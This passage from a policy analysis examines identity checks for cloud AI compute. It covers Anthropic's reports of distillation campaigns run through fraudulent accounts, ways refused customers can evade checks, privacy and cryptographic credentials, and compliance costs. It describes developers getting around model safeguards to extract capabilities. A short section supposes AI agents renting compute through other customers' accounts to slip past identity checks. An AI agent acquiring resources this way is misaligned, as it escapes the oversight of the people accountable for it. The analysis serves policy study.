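Anthropic is the only source for these numbers. It attributes the campaigns to the developers with high confidence, but it has a commercial interest in stopping the campaigns and supports export controls on chips for China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* notes that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese companies in February. Those accusations make the general pattern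 more believable, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts. The counts cover only what Anthropic detected, so the true totals could be higher.

The accounts got past fairly light sign-up checks. Anthropic can require a user to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale, and it bans accounts that fail. It does not say how many accounts this has removed. It has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. Careful vetting may have kept the copiers out, but they may also have preferred models that were easier to reach, or Anthropic may have missed an attempt.

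The same methods would work better for renting many small cloud servers than for training a large model. Thousands of small accounts can each send questions to Claude, but they can't easily provide a cluster of closely connected chips. Heavy use also makes fraudulent accounts easier to detect. At the peak described in the September report, Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges each per day.

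### AI agents as customers

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may eventually be among the customers trying to get past these checks. In tests published in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents struggled to pass identity checks, though newer models were getting better at the tasks involved in obtaining compute. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so a provider would be unwise to assume that they still fail.

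An agent may not need to pass a check, because it can rent compute through the account of a customer who has already passed one. The provider's records would then lead to a real person or company, who may not know what the agent was doing. If the provider held the account owner responsible for how the agent used the compute, the owner would at least have a reason to supervise the agent.

### Where refused customers can go

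A refused customer can try a smaller provider, a cloud in another country or an intermediary, or it can run its own chips. These options make a refusal less useful, and the customer may end up with a provider that keeps worse records.

How far customer checks can reach depends partly on how much AI compute is for rent and who controls it. The rented share is difficult to estimate, because companies such as Google and Microsoft can use the same data centers for their own models and for customers. The location of AI compute is a little easier to estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the computing performance in its data in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so these shares are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a check that applied only in the United States would cover most AI computing power,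 but a customer looking for a thousand chips could still find them elsewhere.

Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, and that many smaller specialist cloud companies around the world also served these customers. If Google and Microsoft had stopped, some of that business would probably have gone to the smaller companies.

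A small provider can also grow quickly to serve one large customer. Aolani told reporters it was operating about $100 million of hardware at the time of the ByteDance deal, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The planned cluster would cost about 25 times as much. Even if every large cloud had refused ByteDance, the deal could still have gone ahead as long as Aolani could buy the servers. This is a reason for checks on chip sales as well as rentals, since a new provider has to get its chips from somewhere.

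Chinese companies can also rent from one another abroad. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (August 2026) reported that Chinese cloud companies and data center operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A provider with a Chinese parent is unlikely to turn away a Chinese customer because of an American policy. However, the provider may have trouble getting American chips itself and have to use slower ones.

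Intermediaries are harder to deal with, because the provider may not realize that a refused customer has come back. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a company that had no obvious link to it and resold access to American AI models. In the company-formation experiment, tax havens became strict while richer countries stayed lax, so a criminal could buy a shell company in a richer country. Cloud checks would have the same weakness if only some countries enforced them.

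A customer that wants to train large models can avoid a provider's checks most completely by owning chips. Chinese companies can use domestic chips, and some have reportedly used smuggled American ones. These routes take time and money, and smuggling carries legal risks. A hacker who needs one server has little reason to take them, because it is much easier to find a careless provider or use somebody else's account.

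The effect of displacing a customer also depends on where the customer goes. A Chinese company that left a Malaysian data center for one in Virginia would still have compute, but American officials could investigate it more easily. An attacker who moved from an American provider to one that ignores foreign police would be harder to trace.

### The case for checks that don't stop everyone

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that completely stopping the fraudulent accounts used to access the company's models is very difficult but that slowing them down is worthwhile, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Defenders of customer checks can make the same argument about rented compute, since checks may raise a barred customer's costs, delay its access and leave records that investigators can use.

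The strongest evidence is for keeping records. Anthropic connected the accounts in its February cases to particular developers through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers at the company. The accounts were fraudulent, so the identifying details came mainly from records of how people had used them. A provider that collected passports but kept no usage records would have had much less information with which to identify the developers.

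Identity records matter more when a legitimate business collects them honestly. Findley and colleagues quote a reply from one company-formation firm that explained its confidentiality policy as "no information is taken, so none can be given". Police cannot get customers' names from such a firm, even under pressure, because it never recorded them.

Records do not deter a customer who has little to fear from investigators. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, and all three appear again in its September report. Investigators can do much more with a name if they can reach the person, seize the company's assets or persuade its suppliers to stop serving it.

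There is some evidence that customers who arouse suspicion have to pay more and approach more firms to stay anonymous, but the prices vary enormously. In the company-formation experiment, one US firm offered the customer with the terrorism profile anonymity for an extra $25. Another told a customer with the same profile that it would not consider putting its name on such a company for less than $5,000 a month. In the international sample, the terrorism profile had to approach about 18 firms to get an offer without ID, compared with about 12 for the low-risk customer. Having to send about six more emails is not much of a deterrent, so a check probably has to make each new attempt harder than sending an email to make a real difference.

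Evidence about delay is mixed. Anthropic acknowledges that Alibaba's traffic quickly resumed after the ban. But Zhipu, another Chinese developer, eventually gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model, which had stronger safeguards, and turned to other models that it considered less protected. Those safeguards limited what the model would do rather than identifying the user. The case suggests that safeguards can partly succeed, because determined customers will settle for something worse if the best option is too difficult.

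The potential delay is much longer for large training runs. A company that could rent 36,000 B200s would need about 36 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. If checks held it to 333 B200s, just under the November 2026 limit, the same work would take about ten and a half years. If it rented 333 from each of ten unconnected providers, the work would take a little over a year, assuming it could combine them without losing speed, which would be difficult. Even an imperfect check could set a developer back several generations of models. But there would be no delay if one provider with enough chips accepted a false account of who owns the customer.

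## Privacy costs and ways to prove less

Providers have to collect more evidence to catch false claims about who owns a customer, and that evidence can cause harm if it leaks. A stolen passport scan can help a thief impersonate its owner in an identity check. Rivals could use a list of who rents which chips to infer what a company is about to release. Providers could avoid collecting some of this evidence by using cryptography that lets a customer prove one fact from a document without handing over the document.

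### What a customer file contains

Some of this information is much more sensitive than the rest, and some is easier for investigators to get. The last column of the table describes US law, which matters most because American companies dominate the cloud market.

| Information | Who usually holds it | What it could expose | What US investigators usually need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | The provider | Who is behind a server | A subpoena, which a judge need not approve |
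| Copies of identity documents | The provider, or a firm that runs its checks | Enough to impersonate the customer | A court order |
| Ownership | The provider or reseller, perhaps a chip seller | Private investors and family holdings | A court order, though BIS can inspect export records directly |
| Purpose | The provider's sales staff | Unannounced products | A court order |
| Usage | The provider | Where and when people work, the size of training runs | A subpoena for connection logs, a court order for most other records |
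| Code, data and models | The customer, on the provider's machines | The customer's whole business | A warrant |

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers have to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad.

Customer checks rarely need the data in the last row of the table. The data in the other rows can still be harmful, especially when combined. For example, a passport copy identifies a person, and connection logs may show where that person was at a particular time.

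### Stolen documents

Providers often hire other companies to examine documents and help customers who fail a check, so copies can end up in several places. In September 2025, attackers stole identity documents from the system of a contractor for Discord, a chat service. Discord said in October that the theft might have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users. The attackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, but Discord rejected the larger figures as part of an attempt to extort money. No independent count appears to be public.

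The contractor used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. A cloud provider would need a similar appeals process for genuine customers who fail the automatic check. If the check wrongly rejected 2% of genuine customers, as in the earlier invented example, a provider with a million of them could end up holding appeal documents from 20,000 people. The appeals system therefore needs at least as much protection as the main one.

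Deleting documents quickly would limit the damage. Suppose 100,000 customers join a provider each year and stay for three years on average. If the provider keeps every passport scan until two years after the account closes, it will eventually hold about 500,000 scans. If it deletes each scan after 30 days, it will hold about 8,200. The January 2024 proposal would have allowed this, because it would have let a provider keep a description of a document instead of a copy.

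South Korea tried identity checks on a much larger scale. From 2007, its largest websites had to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. Korean websites had long collected national ID numbers for their own reasons, so the law was not solely to blame. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012. It found no clear reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

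### Surveillance and trade secrets

A government can get customer records from a company without stealing them. In 2005, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing a government order about press coverage to a website abroad. The verdict cited account information from Yahoo's Hong Kong business. Even without a copy of his passport, this information helped expose him by connecting the email to his newspaper's office.

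Governments can also recruit a provider's staff. US prosecutors alleged that in 2015 a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts. A dissident who rents a server to host a banned newspaper therefore has to trust the provider's employees as well as its lawyers. David Kaye, the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, urged states in a 2015 report not to make identification a condition for using online services.

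Companies have more to fear from leaks about their plans. Someone who learned how many chips a developer had rented, and for how long, could estimate the size of its training run and guess when a new model would appear. The AI-training reports in the 2024 proposal would have been even more useful to a spy, because they would have covered each developer's security and past breaches. Anyone who stole a set of them could have picked the easiest target.

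### What commenters and foreign customers objected to

i2Coalition (2024), as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition calls itself, told Commerce it had "grave concerns" about the effect on people who value the security of personal and commercial information. It has a commercial interest in avoiding new duties, but many of the people it had in mind had no easy way to object themselves.

The 2024 proposal would have placed most of the privacy burden on foreigners, because it required no further tracking of US persons (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

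Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggest that the French AI company Mistral may have influenced this view, but they expect other allies to share it. Many Europeans already resented the CLOUD Act and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Privacy campaigners could also use the new rules to challenge the legal basis for sending personal data from the EU to the United States.

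US officials could reply, as Allison and Triolo point out, that only a handful of foreign companies could afford to train the most advanced models. This is a good answer to concerns about the AI-training reports, but not about the identity checks, which would have applied to every foreign account.

Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. A cloud provider would only confirm that the developer had filed a report. For example, a French company could tell French officials about a training run and show its American provider a receipt. The American government would learn less and would have to rely on France to notice a problem.

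Civil-liberties groups have argued more broadly against requiring people to show identity documents online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has long opposed laws that require this, partly because databases of documents leak. It has focused mainly on age checks for social media and pornography, which affect far more people than checks on compute rental. The argument also applies to small cloud accounts, but less well to a company ordering thousands of chips.

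### Conflicts with European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the names, addresses and passport details of the people who own and run a company, but not information about the company itself. It applies to a data center in Frankfurt, and often to a provider elsewhere that serves people in the EU.

A provider needs a legal basis for collecting this information. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU or national law, so neither the 2024 proposal nor the November 2026 rule would qualify. A provider would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in being able to buy chips. It would have to show that it needs each item and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. Recording where a customer has its headquarters should pass this test easily, but collecting a passport from everyone who holds 1% of the shares probably would not.

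The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long a company may keep personal data, but the company must delete the data once it no longer needs them. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. A European data center could perhaps justify keeping the result of an ownership check that long, but it would have more trouble justifying keeping the passport scan used in the check.

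Sending the data abroad requires a further justification. A 2023 arrangement lets personal data flow from the EU to American companies that have signed up to a set of privacy commitments. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the arrangement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A data center would need another safeguard, usually a standard contract, to send the data to a server supplier outside the arrangement.

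In 2021, some commenters told Commerce that any rule should be consistent with the GDPR and California's privacy law, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal. Many others wanted Commerce to help American investigators get domain-name records that the GDPR had made harder to obtain. Commerce answered that it had tried to respect national and international obligations. In its view, either the law did not protect the information or an exemption covered its collection.

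The answer is fairly convincing for California, whose privacy law lets companies comply with federal law, but much less so for Europe. The GDPR plainly protects a customer's name and address, and its public-interest exception for transfers covers only interests that EU or national law recognizes. An American interest in catching hackers might match a European one, but a provider could not assume this. Commerce would normally answer the comments on the 2024 proposal in a final rule, which it has not issued.

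### What a data center has to tell its chip seller

The November 2026 rule makes chip sellers ask about a data center's customer checks, so a tenant's details could be passed from Frankfurt to a server builder in Texas and then to BIS in Washington.

Tenants may not have agreed to disclose this information. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need. A data center might have to amend its contracts with tenants, who might then have to amend theirs with their own customers. Some contracts probably also forbid the data center from revealing who its tenants are.

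A chip seller is an awkward recipient of tenant lists because it has its own commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, has invested in CoreWeave, which competes with many of Nvidia's other customers. A data center that gave Nvidia its tenant list would have to trust that nobody would use the list to win business for a competitor.

Suppose a data center in Frankfurt has 40 tenants, and one of them has a parent in Shenzhen. The data center could answer its seller in several ways:

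- It could send the names, owners and chip allocations of all 40. The seller could check everything, but the data center would disclose personal data and trade secrets.
- It could report that it had checked all 40, that 39 had no restricted owners, and that the other could use at most 300 H100s. That is 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit of 12 million. The answer contains no names, but the seller has to trust it.
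- It could have an independent auditor inspect the files and confirm the same numbers. This costs more, but the seller gets better evidence without seeing the tenants' names.

European law favors disclosing no more than the check requires, which probably means using an auditor's summary. It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would accept one. BIS calls for "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership, which describes how thorough the check should be but not who should see the results. Companies can use their comments on the rule to ask BIS to accept audited summaries.

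Katten recommends that data center contracts include the right to audit tenants. A data center with that right could let an auditor exercise it on the seller's behalf, but the auditor would then hold the sensitive files.

### How a signed credential works

A verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that others can check without asking the issuer, could replace many of these files. For example, a company might want to show a provider where its ultimate parent is headquartered, but nothing else.

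1. An issuer, such as a company register or an audit firm, checks the company's documents. It writes down each fact separately, such as the company's name, its directors and its parent's country.
2. The issuer adds a long random number to each fact and runs the two through a hash function, which turns them into a short code. It signs the list of codes and gives the company the list, the facts and the random numbers.
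3. The provider asks for the parent's country and sends a fresh random number of its own, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The company sends the signed list, the country and the random number that belongs to it. It also signs the provider's number with a secret key linked to the credential.
5. The provider recomputes the code for the country and checks that it is on the list. It then checks the issuer's signature, the company's signature and the expiry date.
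6. The provider downloads the issuer's list of revoked credentials and checks that this one isn't on it.

The random numbers in the second step prevent guessing. Without them, the provider could compute the code for each of the roughly 200 countries and find the match. It could do the same with any other fact that has few possible values.

If the provider asks the issuer whether a company's credential has been revoked, the issuer could record the query and learn where the company is renting compute. The provider should therefore download the whole revocation list, which takes up 125 kilobytes for a million credentials at one bit each. In June 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and many others called for identity systems that can't "phone home" to the issuer in this way.

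With this method, the company shows the same signed list every time, so two providers that compared their records would see that they had the same customer, even if neither had learned its name. To prevent this, the issuer can supply many single-use credentials, or the company can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A simple zero-knowledge proof shows that someone knows a secret number x. Everyone knows a number g and the value y = g^x, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. With a very large prime, nobody can feasibly work out x from y. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The checker replies with a random challenge c, and the prover sends s = r + cx. The checker then tests whether:

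g^s = t × y^c

With the toy values g = 2, x = 7 and a prime of 23, y is 13. If r = 4, then t = 16. If the challenge is 3, then s = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Both sides of the test leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so the prover passes. The checker learns nothing about x from s, because the random r hides it. A cheat who guessed the challenge in advance could fake an answer, so real systems pick the challenge from a range far too large to guess.

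### Proving "not owned from an embargoed country"

A company can use a more elaborate proof of this sort to show that its parent's country is not on the restricted list, without saying which country it is. Suppose the credential gives each country its standard three-digit code, such as 702 for Singapore, 156 for China and 446 for Macau. To keep the example short, let the restricted list contain only China and Macau. The company has to show that this product is not zero, where p is the parent's code:

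(p − 156) × (p − 446)

For a Singapore parent, the product is 546 × 256 = 139,776. For a Chinese parent, the first bracket is zero, so the product is zero. The company can keep p secret and prove that it knows a number that gives 1 when multiplied by the product. No such number exists if the product is zero. In the same proof, the company shows that p comes from a valid credential signed by the issuer.

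The real list is longer and can change. Katten lists 24 arms-embargoed countries besides Macau, while the National Law Review lists 22. An issuer that signed "not restricted" might therefore be using a different list from the provider's. It is safer for the issuer to sign the country and for the provider to send its own dated list with each request.

This proof would answer the license question about the parent, but it would not complete the broader customer check, which covers every owner. To complete that check, the issuer would have to trace every owner and sign a statement giving the smallest holding it looked for, how it defined control and when it finished. Few issuers could honestly sign such a statement about a large listed company.

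Larkfield, the Singapore company in the earlier example, could not honestly prove that it has no restricted owner, because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. It could instead claim to have no credential, as most companies still could. The provider should therefore treat a missing proof as a reason to ask for documents, not as evidence of a restricted owner. The proof would most help a Singapore company whose founder wants privacy, since the company could show that it has no restricted owner without naming her.

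The data center could also forward the proof to its chip seller, who could verify it without learning the tenant's name. But valid proofs would not show that the data center had forwarded one for every tenant, so an auditor would still have to compare the number of proofs with the data center's bills.

### Europe's identity wallets

The EU is building a system that could carry such credentials. Under a 2024 regulation, every member state must offer at least one digital identity wallet by late December 2026. People can use it to store a signed record of their identity and other documents on a phone. Italy has offered a national wallet in a government app since 2024, while Germany planned to launch its EU wallet in early January 2027.

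The identity record includes the holder's name, date and place of birth, and nationality, which the holder can disclose separately. Proving nationality alone would often not be enough under US rules, which can also depend on where a person is or where a company's parent has its headquarters.

Companies that ask for data from a wallet have to register and declare what they intend to request. They can't refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user, so an American identity rule presumably wouldn't justify a refusal. From late 2027, many larger companies that have a legal or contractual duty to use strong authentication must accept a wallet if the user wants to use one. A cloud provider without such a duty may not have to accept one.

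The first wallets mainly use signed lists of codes, as in the six steps above, rather than zero-knowledge proofs. Cryptographers criticized this design in 2024 because companies could link a person's visits. Frigo and Shelat reported in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) that a phone could produce a zero-knowledge proof from a standard digital identity document in only about 1.2 seconds.

Businesses will probably have to wait longer for a wallet. The 2024 regulation mentions companies as well as people, but the European Commission proposed a separate business wallet in November 2025, which the European Parliament and member states do not appear to have adopted yet. Companies could use it to store licenses and show that an employee may act for them. Public authorities would have to accept it, but private companies would not. Outside the EU, the foundation behind the legal entity identifier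 already offers a signed version of the identifier, which could help a provider connect a company to any parent named in the company's public record.

### What a proof can't do

A signature shows who issued a credential and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the issuer checked anything. A credential from one of the firms that asked for no identification in the company-formation experiment would pass every cryptographic test. Providers would need a list of trusted issuers, and someone would have to test those issuers and remove careless ones.

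A credential can also go out of date. If a Shenzhen company buys a tenant on 10 March, a credential issued to that tenant on 1 March will still look valid until it expires or the issuer learns of the sale. Short expiry dates help, but the issuer has to repeat its check at each renewal.

A proof of ownership does not show what the customer wants to do, so the provider would still have to ask whom the work is for. A customer can also lend its credential to someone else.

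Hiding customers' names makes sanctions checks harder. A customer could prove that its exact name is not on a list, but this would miss a listing under a different spelling. A trusted issuer could compare the name with the list before signing the customer's credential, but it would have to repeat the comparison whenever the list changed.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs alone do not protect privacy, partly because they don't stop companies from asking for more information than they need. A provider that accepted a proof of nationality could still demand the customer's name, or get it from a payment card.

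Proving less can leave investigators with too little information. If a provider keeps only a proof that an attacker was not from a restricted country, it has no name to give the police. The provider would also fall short of the 2024 proposal, which required a name and address. A customer could encrypt its name so that only an independent trustee could read it, and prove that the encrypted name matches its credential. The trustee would decrypt the name if a court ordered it to. Customers would have to trust the trustee to resist improper demands. But if the provider stored the encrypted name and the trustee stored only the key, a thief would have to break into both to learn the name.

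## Compliance costs and who loses access

An ordinary document check costs a provider money, and the auditors, trustees and credential issuers who could make checks less intrusive also have to be paid. The provider can absorb the cost, pass it on to customers, or stop serving those who bring in too little revenue to justify it.

### What Commerce expected providers to spend

The Commerce Department published a detailed cost estimate with its January 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024). The table shows what one provider would spend.

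| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Once: reading the rule | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Once: writing an identity program | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Once: teaching foreign resellers the rules | $15,730 | $15,730 |
| Yearly: checking new customers | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Yearly: updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Yearly: certifying it to Commerce | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Yearly: handling reports on resellers and AI training | $4,084 | $11,000 |

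Commerce assumed that between a quarter and three-quarters of providers would bear the reseller and reporting costs. It estimated the total cost to the industry at between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837, or whether each would have 100 or 1,000 new accounts a year to check.

The low estimate assumes that 20 providers would check a combined 2,000 new accounts a year. That total is implausibly low if the 20 include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In both estimates, providers would spend slightly more on updating the written program than on checking customers.

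Commerce's cost estimate counted only staff time, at $118 an hour for a manager and $157 for a lawyer. A check takes a manager about 20 minutes, so it costs about $39. Commerce left out software and the costs that foreign resellers would bear. It also lacked the data to value the rule's benefits precisely, so its analysis can't show whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

### What commenters disputed

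The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called these estimates unrealistic. It cited a 2022 survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, 13 to 115 times Commerce's figure. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Commerce spread one-off costs over ten years at 7% interest. By that method, $1 million comes to about $133,000 a year, more than Commerce's highest estimate of a provider's total annual compliance cost.

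Both figures are weak evidence. Global banks presumably review many companies with complicated finances, and the $1 million figure comes from one unnamed firm whose trade body opposed the rule. But the coalition is right that Commerce left out engineering costs. Most sign-up systems are built to take payments, and adapting them to handle passports costs money.

An average cost per check also hides large differences between customers. Automated document checks often cost only a few dollars per person, but tracing a chain of holding companies can take staff days. Suppose a provider checks 980 individuals automatically for $3 each and 20 companies that each take a manager three working days. At Commerce's hourly rate, each company costs $2,832. The average is about $60 per customer, but the 20 companies account for 95% of the total. Commerce's $39 may therefore be a reasonable average but a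 poor estimate for almost every customer.

### Why small accounts and small providers bear more

Suppose every check costs $50. A provider that earns a 20% profit on a customer paying $20 a month needs more than a year to recover that cost. On a $2 million contract with the same profit margin, the check would take about 0.01% of the profit, and a $4,500 review would take about 1%.

The provider also pays for checks on people who never become customers. If each check costs $50 and one applicant in five fails or gives up after the provider has paid for it, the provider spends $62.50 on checks for each customer it gains. The 2024 proposal also covered free trials, which bring in no revenue at first, so a provider might stop offering them abroad.

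Small providers spread set-up costs over fewer customers. The coalition member's $133,000 a year comes to about $67 per customer for a provider with 2,000 new foreign customers a year, but 7 cents for one with 2 million. A small provider can reduce this by hiring an identity-checking company, although it still has to connect its systems and probably pays more per check than a large buyer. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Voci argued that the cost would be prohibitive, especially for small businesses and new entrants. If Commerce kept the identity checks, he wanted it to vary them by a provider's size, complexity, products and risk.

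### Who could be shut out

Cloud providers generally don't publish figures on whom they turn away, so most of the likely effects can only be inferred. A refugee with an expired passport, or someone whose national ID card the software can't read, may be honest and still fail a document check. Checking credit or phone records instead may not help, because someone new to a country often has none.

Students and independent researchers usually have identity documents but bring providers little money. Under the proposal, an Indian student in Boston would count as a US person during term and as a foreign person at home in Mumbai over the summer, so her provider might require a passport in July that it hadn't needed in May. A university can solve this by renting compute in its own name and vouching for its students, but that doesn't help researchers without an institution.

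New companies may struggle to document their owners, because the venture capital funds that invest in them may have promised their own investors confidentiality. A start-up that needs 1,000 chips would also lose months if it began with ten to build up a record.

Providers may refuse customers in countries they consider risky for reasons that have nothing to do with the customers themselves. Suppose a provider earns $10,000 a year from a small country whose company register and ID cards it doesn't understand. Paying a lawyer $157 an hour to study them would cost more than a year's revenue after 64 hours, so the provider may leave the country instead. Customers in Malaysia, Indonesia and the three other countries where AI chips now need a US license may also have few local alternatives.

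Affiliates of companies in embargoed countries are partly the intended targets, but the November 2026 rule doesn't distinguish a front company from a long-established business. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Sweden, but its majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou. A chip seller would therefore apparently need a license to supply a foreign data center that rented 758 H100s to Volvo, even if Volvo used them only to develop safer cars. The seller wouldn't need one if Volvo rented 100. But some operators might refuse to rent Volvo even that many, because telling a chip seller that they have no Chinese-owned tenants is easier than documenting how many chips each tenant uses.

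### How banks dropped whole classes of customers

De-risking of this kind is much better documented in banking. The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) examines the accounts that large international banks hold for smaller banks abroad. Without one, a small bank can't easily make payments in dollars or euros. The Bank surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller ones. Roughly half the authorities, a slightly higher share of the smaller banks and three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in these relationships. The Caribbean seemed worst affected. Most banks that lost an account had so far found a replacement, sometimes at a much higher price.

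The World Bank also surveyed money-transfer firms, which many migrants use to send money home. Of the 82 firms that responded, 28% could no longer get banking services, and 45% had agents who couldn't. Three-quarters of the firms without a bank stayed in business through other channels. The remaining quarter made up 7% of respondents, or about six firms.

The Center for Global Development's *Two World Bank Surveys Provide (Imperfect) Evidence* (2015) warns that firms that had lost accounts may have been more likely to respond. The banking survey also counted how many banks had cut relationships, not the net number of relationships lost. British regulatory data showed no unexpected fall in the number of money-transfer firms, even though several had reported losing accounts.

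Later surveys found similar patterns. The World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation surveyed 300 banks in 92 countries, and 27% reported fewer relationships with banks abroad, according to PYMNTS's *Correspondent Banking Declines Amid Regulatory Pressures, Says IMF*. In sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was 35%. The SME Finance Forum reports that 62% of participants in an International Chamber of Commerce survey had declined trade-finance deals because of anti-money-laundering and KYC rules. That figure includes anyone who had declined even one deal for this reason, and some of those deals may have been criminal.

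Charities more often face delays than refusal. The Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on the issue, found that two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services. Its sample contained 305 nonprofits, according to American Banker's *Another victim of bank de-risking*. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that 37% had delayed transfers and 33% had higher fees, while banks had refused to open accounts for 10% and closed the accounts of 6%.

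The burden of customer checks may fall unevenly. In a British study, 68% of the Muslim-led charities that responded had difficulty opening bank accounts, and 42% had lost banking services completely, according to Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*. Charities that had problems with banks may have been more likely to respond. The Charity & Security Network ran a newer survey in late 2025, but only 20 nonprofits and 11 financial institutions and funders took part, too few to show whether access has improved.

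### Why banks did it, and whether clouds would

In a 2023 strategy, the US Treasury identified profitability as the "primary factor" in banks' de-risking decisions, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Treasury Issues ‘De-Risking Strategy’*. Banks told Treasury that they tend to avoid a class of customers if serving it could expose them to action by regulators or law enforcement, Thomson Reuters reports. De-risking most affected money-transfer firms, charities in high-risk places and foreign banks with few transactions. The US Treasury (2023) warned that it can delay humanitarian aid and remittances.

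Treasury consulted widely with banks and the customers they had dropped for its de-risking strategy. Such interviews reveal motives better than they measure how many people lost accounts. Lawyers still criticized the strategy's account of motives. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023) faults its explanation of why banks dropped customers, and Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* argues that Treasury downplayed the government's own role. Low profits and regulatory pressure are compatible explanations, because a customer is less profitable if a regulator might fine the bank for serving it.

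Cloud providers would have some of the same motives. A foreign reseller resembles a small foreign bank, since the provider sees one account but has to worry about everyone behind it. Large banks told the World Bank that they had no explicit legal duty to check their customers' customers, but they erred on the side of caution because they were unsure what regulators expected. Chip sellers now face similar uncertainty about a data center's tenants.

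A refused cloud customer usually has more alternatives than a refused bank. Payments in dollars depend on banks with access to the American financial system, while small amounts of compute are for sale in many countries. But a customer can still lose nearly all access if every provider decides to refuse it for the same reasons. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* describes how nearly all banks decided not to serve Somali-American money-transfer firms. Each bank may have had a defensible reason, but together their refusals left the firms without adequate banking.

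### Whether the largest clouds would gain

When Commerce proposed the rule, it believed that four large companies dominated the cloud market, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the rule's broad scope to cover smaller companies too, in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*. Those companies would have higher costs per customer and less money to fight a penalty. A customer who had already passed Amazon's check might also prefer to stay with Amazon rather than send a passport to an unfamiliar company.

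Large clouds have this advantage only if the checks cover small accounts. A specialist that rents thousands of chips to each of 30 customers could check all of them thoroughly for less than the price of one server. Under the November 2026 rule, size can be a disadvantage, because a global cloud may have to add up restricted customers' compute across all its linked data centers. A rule that covers even $20 accounts would therefore probably help the largest clouds, while a rule that covers only large AI orders might make little difference.

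### Whether foreign customers would leave American providers

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought American companies would lose business because of identity checks, as they would from the account bans that commenters had criticized in 2021. It expected foreign rivals to attract customers with lower prices and fewer questions, especially business customers who would otherwise have to reveal their owners. Voci added that foreign providers generally don't verify identity, and that Chinese cloud providers were selling below cost in emerging markets.

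These warnings may exaggerate the effect in Europe. The proposal didn't cover American providers' foreign subsidiaries, and many European customers sign their contracts with a subsidiary in Ireland or Luxembourg. But a subsidiary that sold its parent's services might have counted as a foreign reseller, in which case its customers might still have faced the checks.

European governments also had other reasons to want their own clouds. Voci lists several projects that could exclude American providers, including Gaia-X, which aims to set common European standards, and SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that limits foreign ownership. India subsidizes AI chips for its start-ups and researchers, and Japan has subsidized domestic cloud companies. South Korea announced plans in 2025 to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Most of these plans rely on American hardware, so they offer more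 independence from American cloud companies than from American export rules.

There is much more evidence that customers intend to switch providers than that they have done so. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 61% of technology chiefs in Western Europe said that geopolitics would lead them to rely more on local cloud providers. Yet Synergy Research estimated in July 2025 that European providers' share of their home market had held steady at about 15% since 2022, after falling from 29% in 2017. American providers have tried to keep worried customers by offering separate European services, such as the one Amazon opened in Germany in January 2026.

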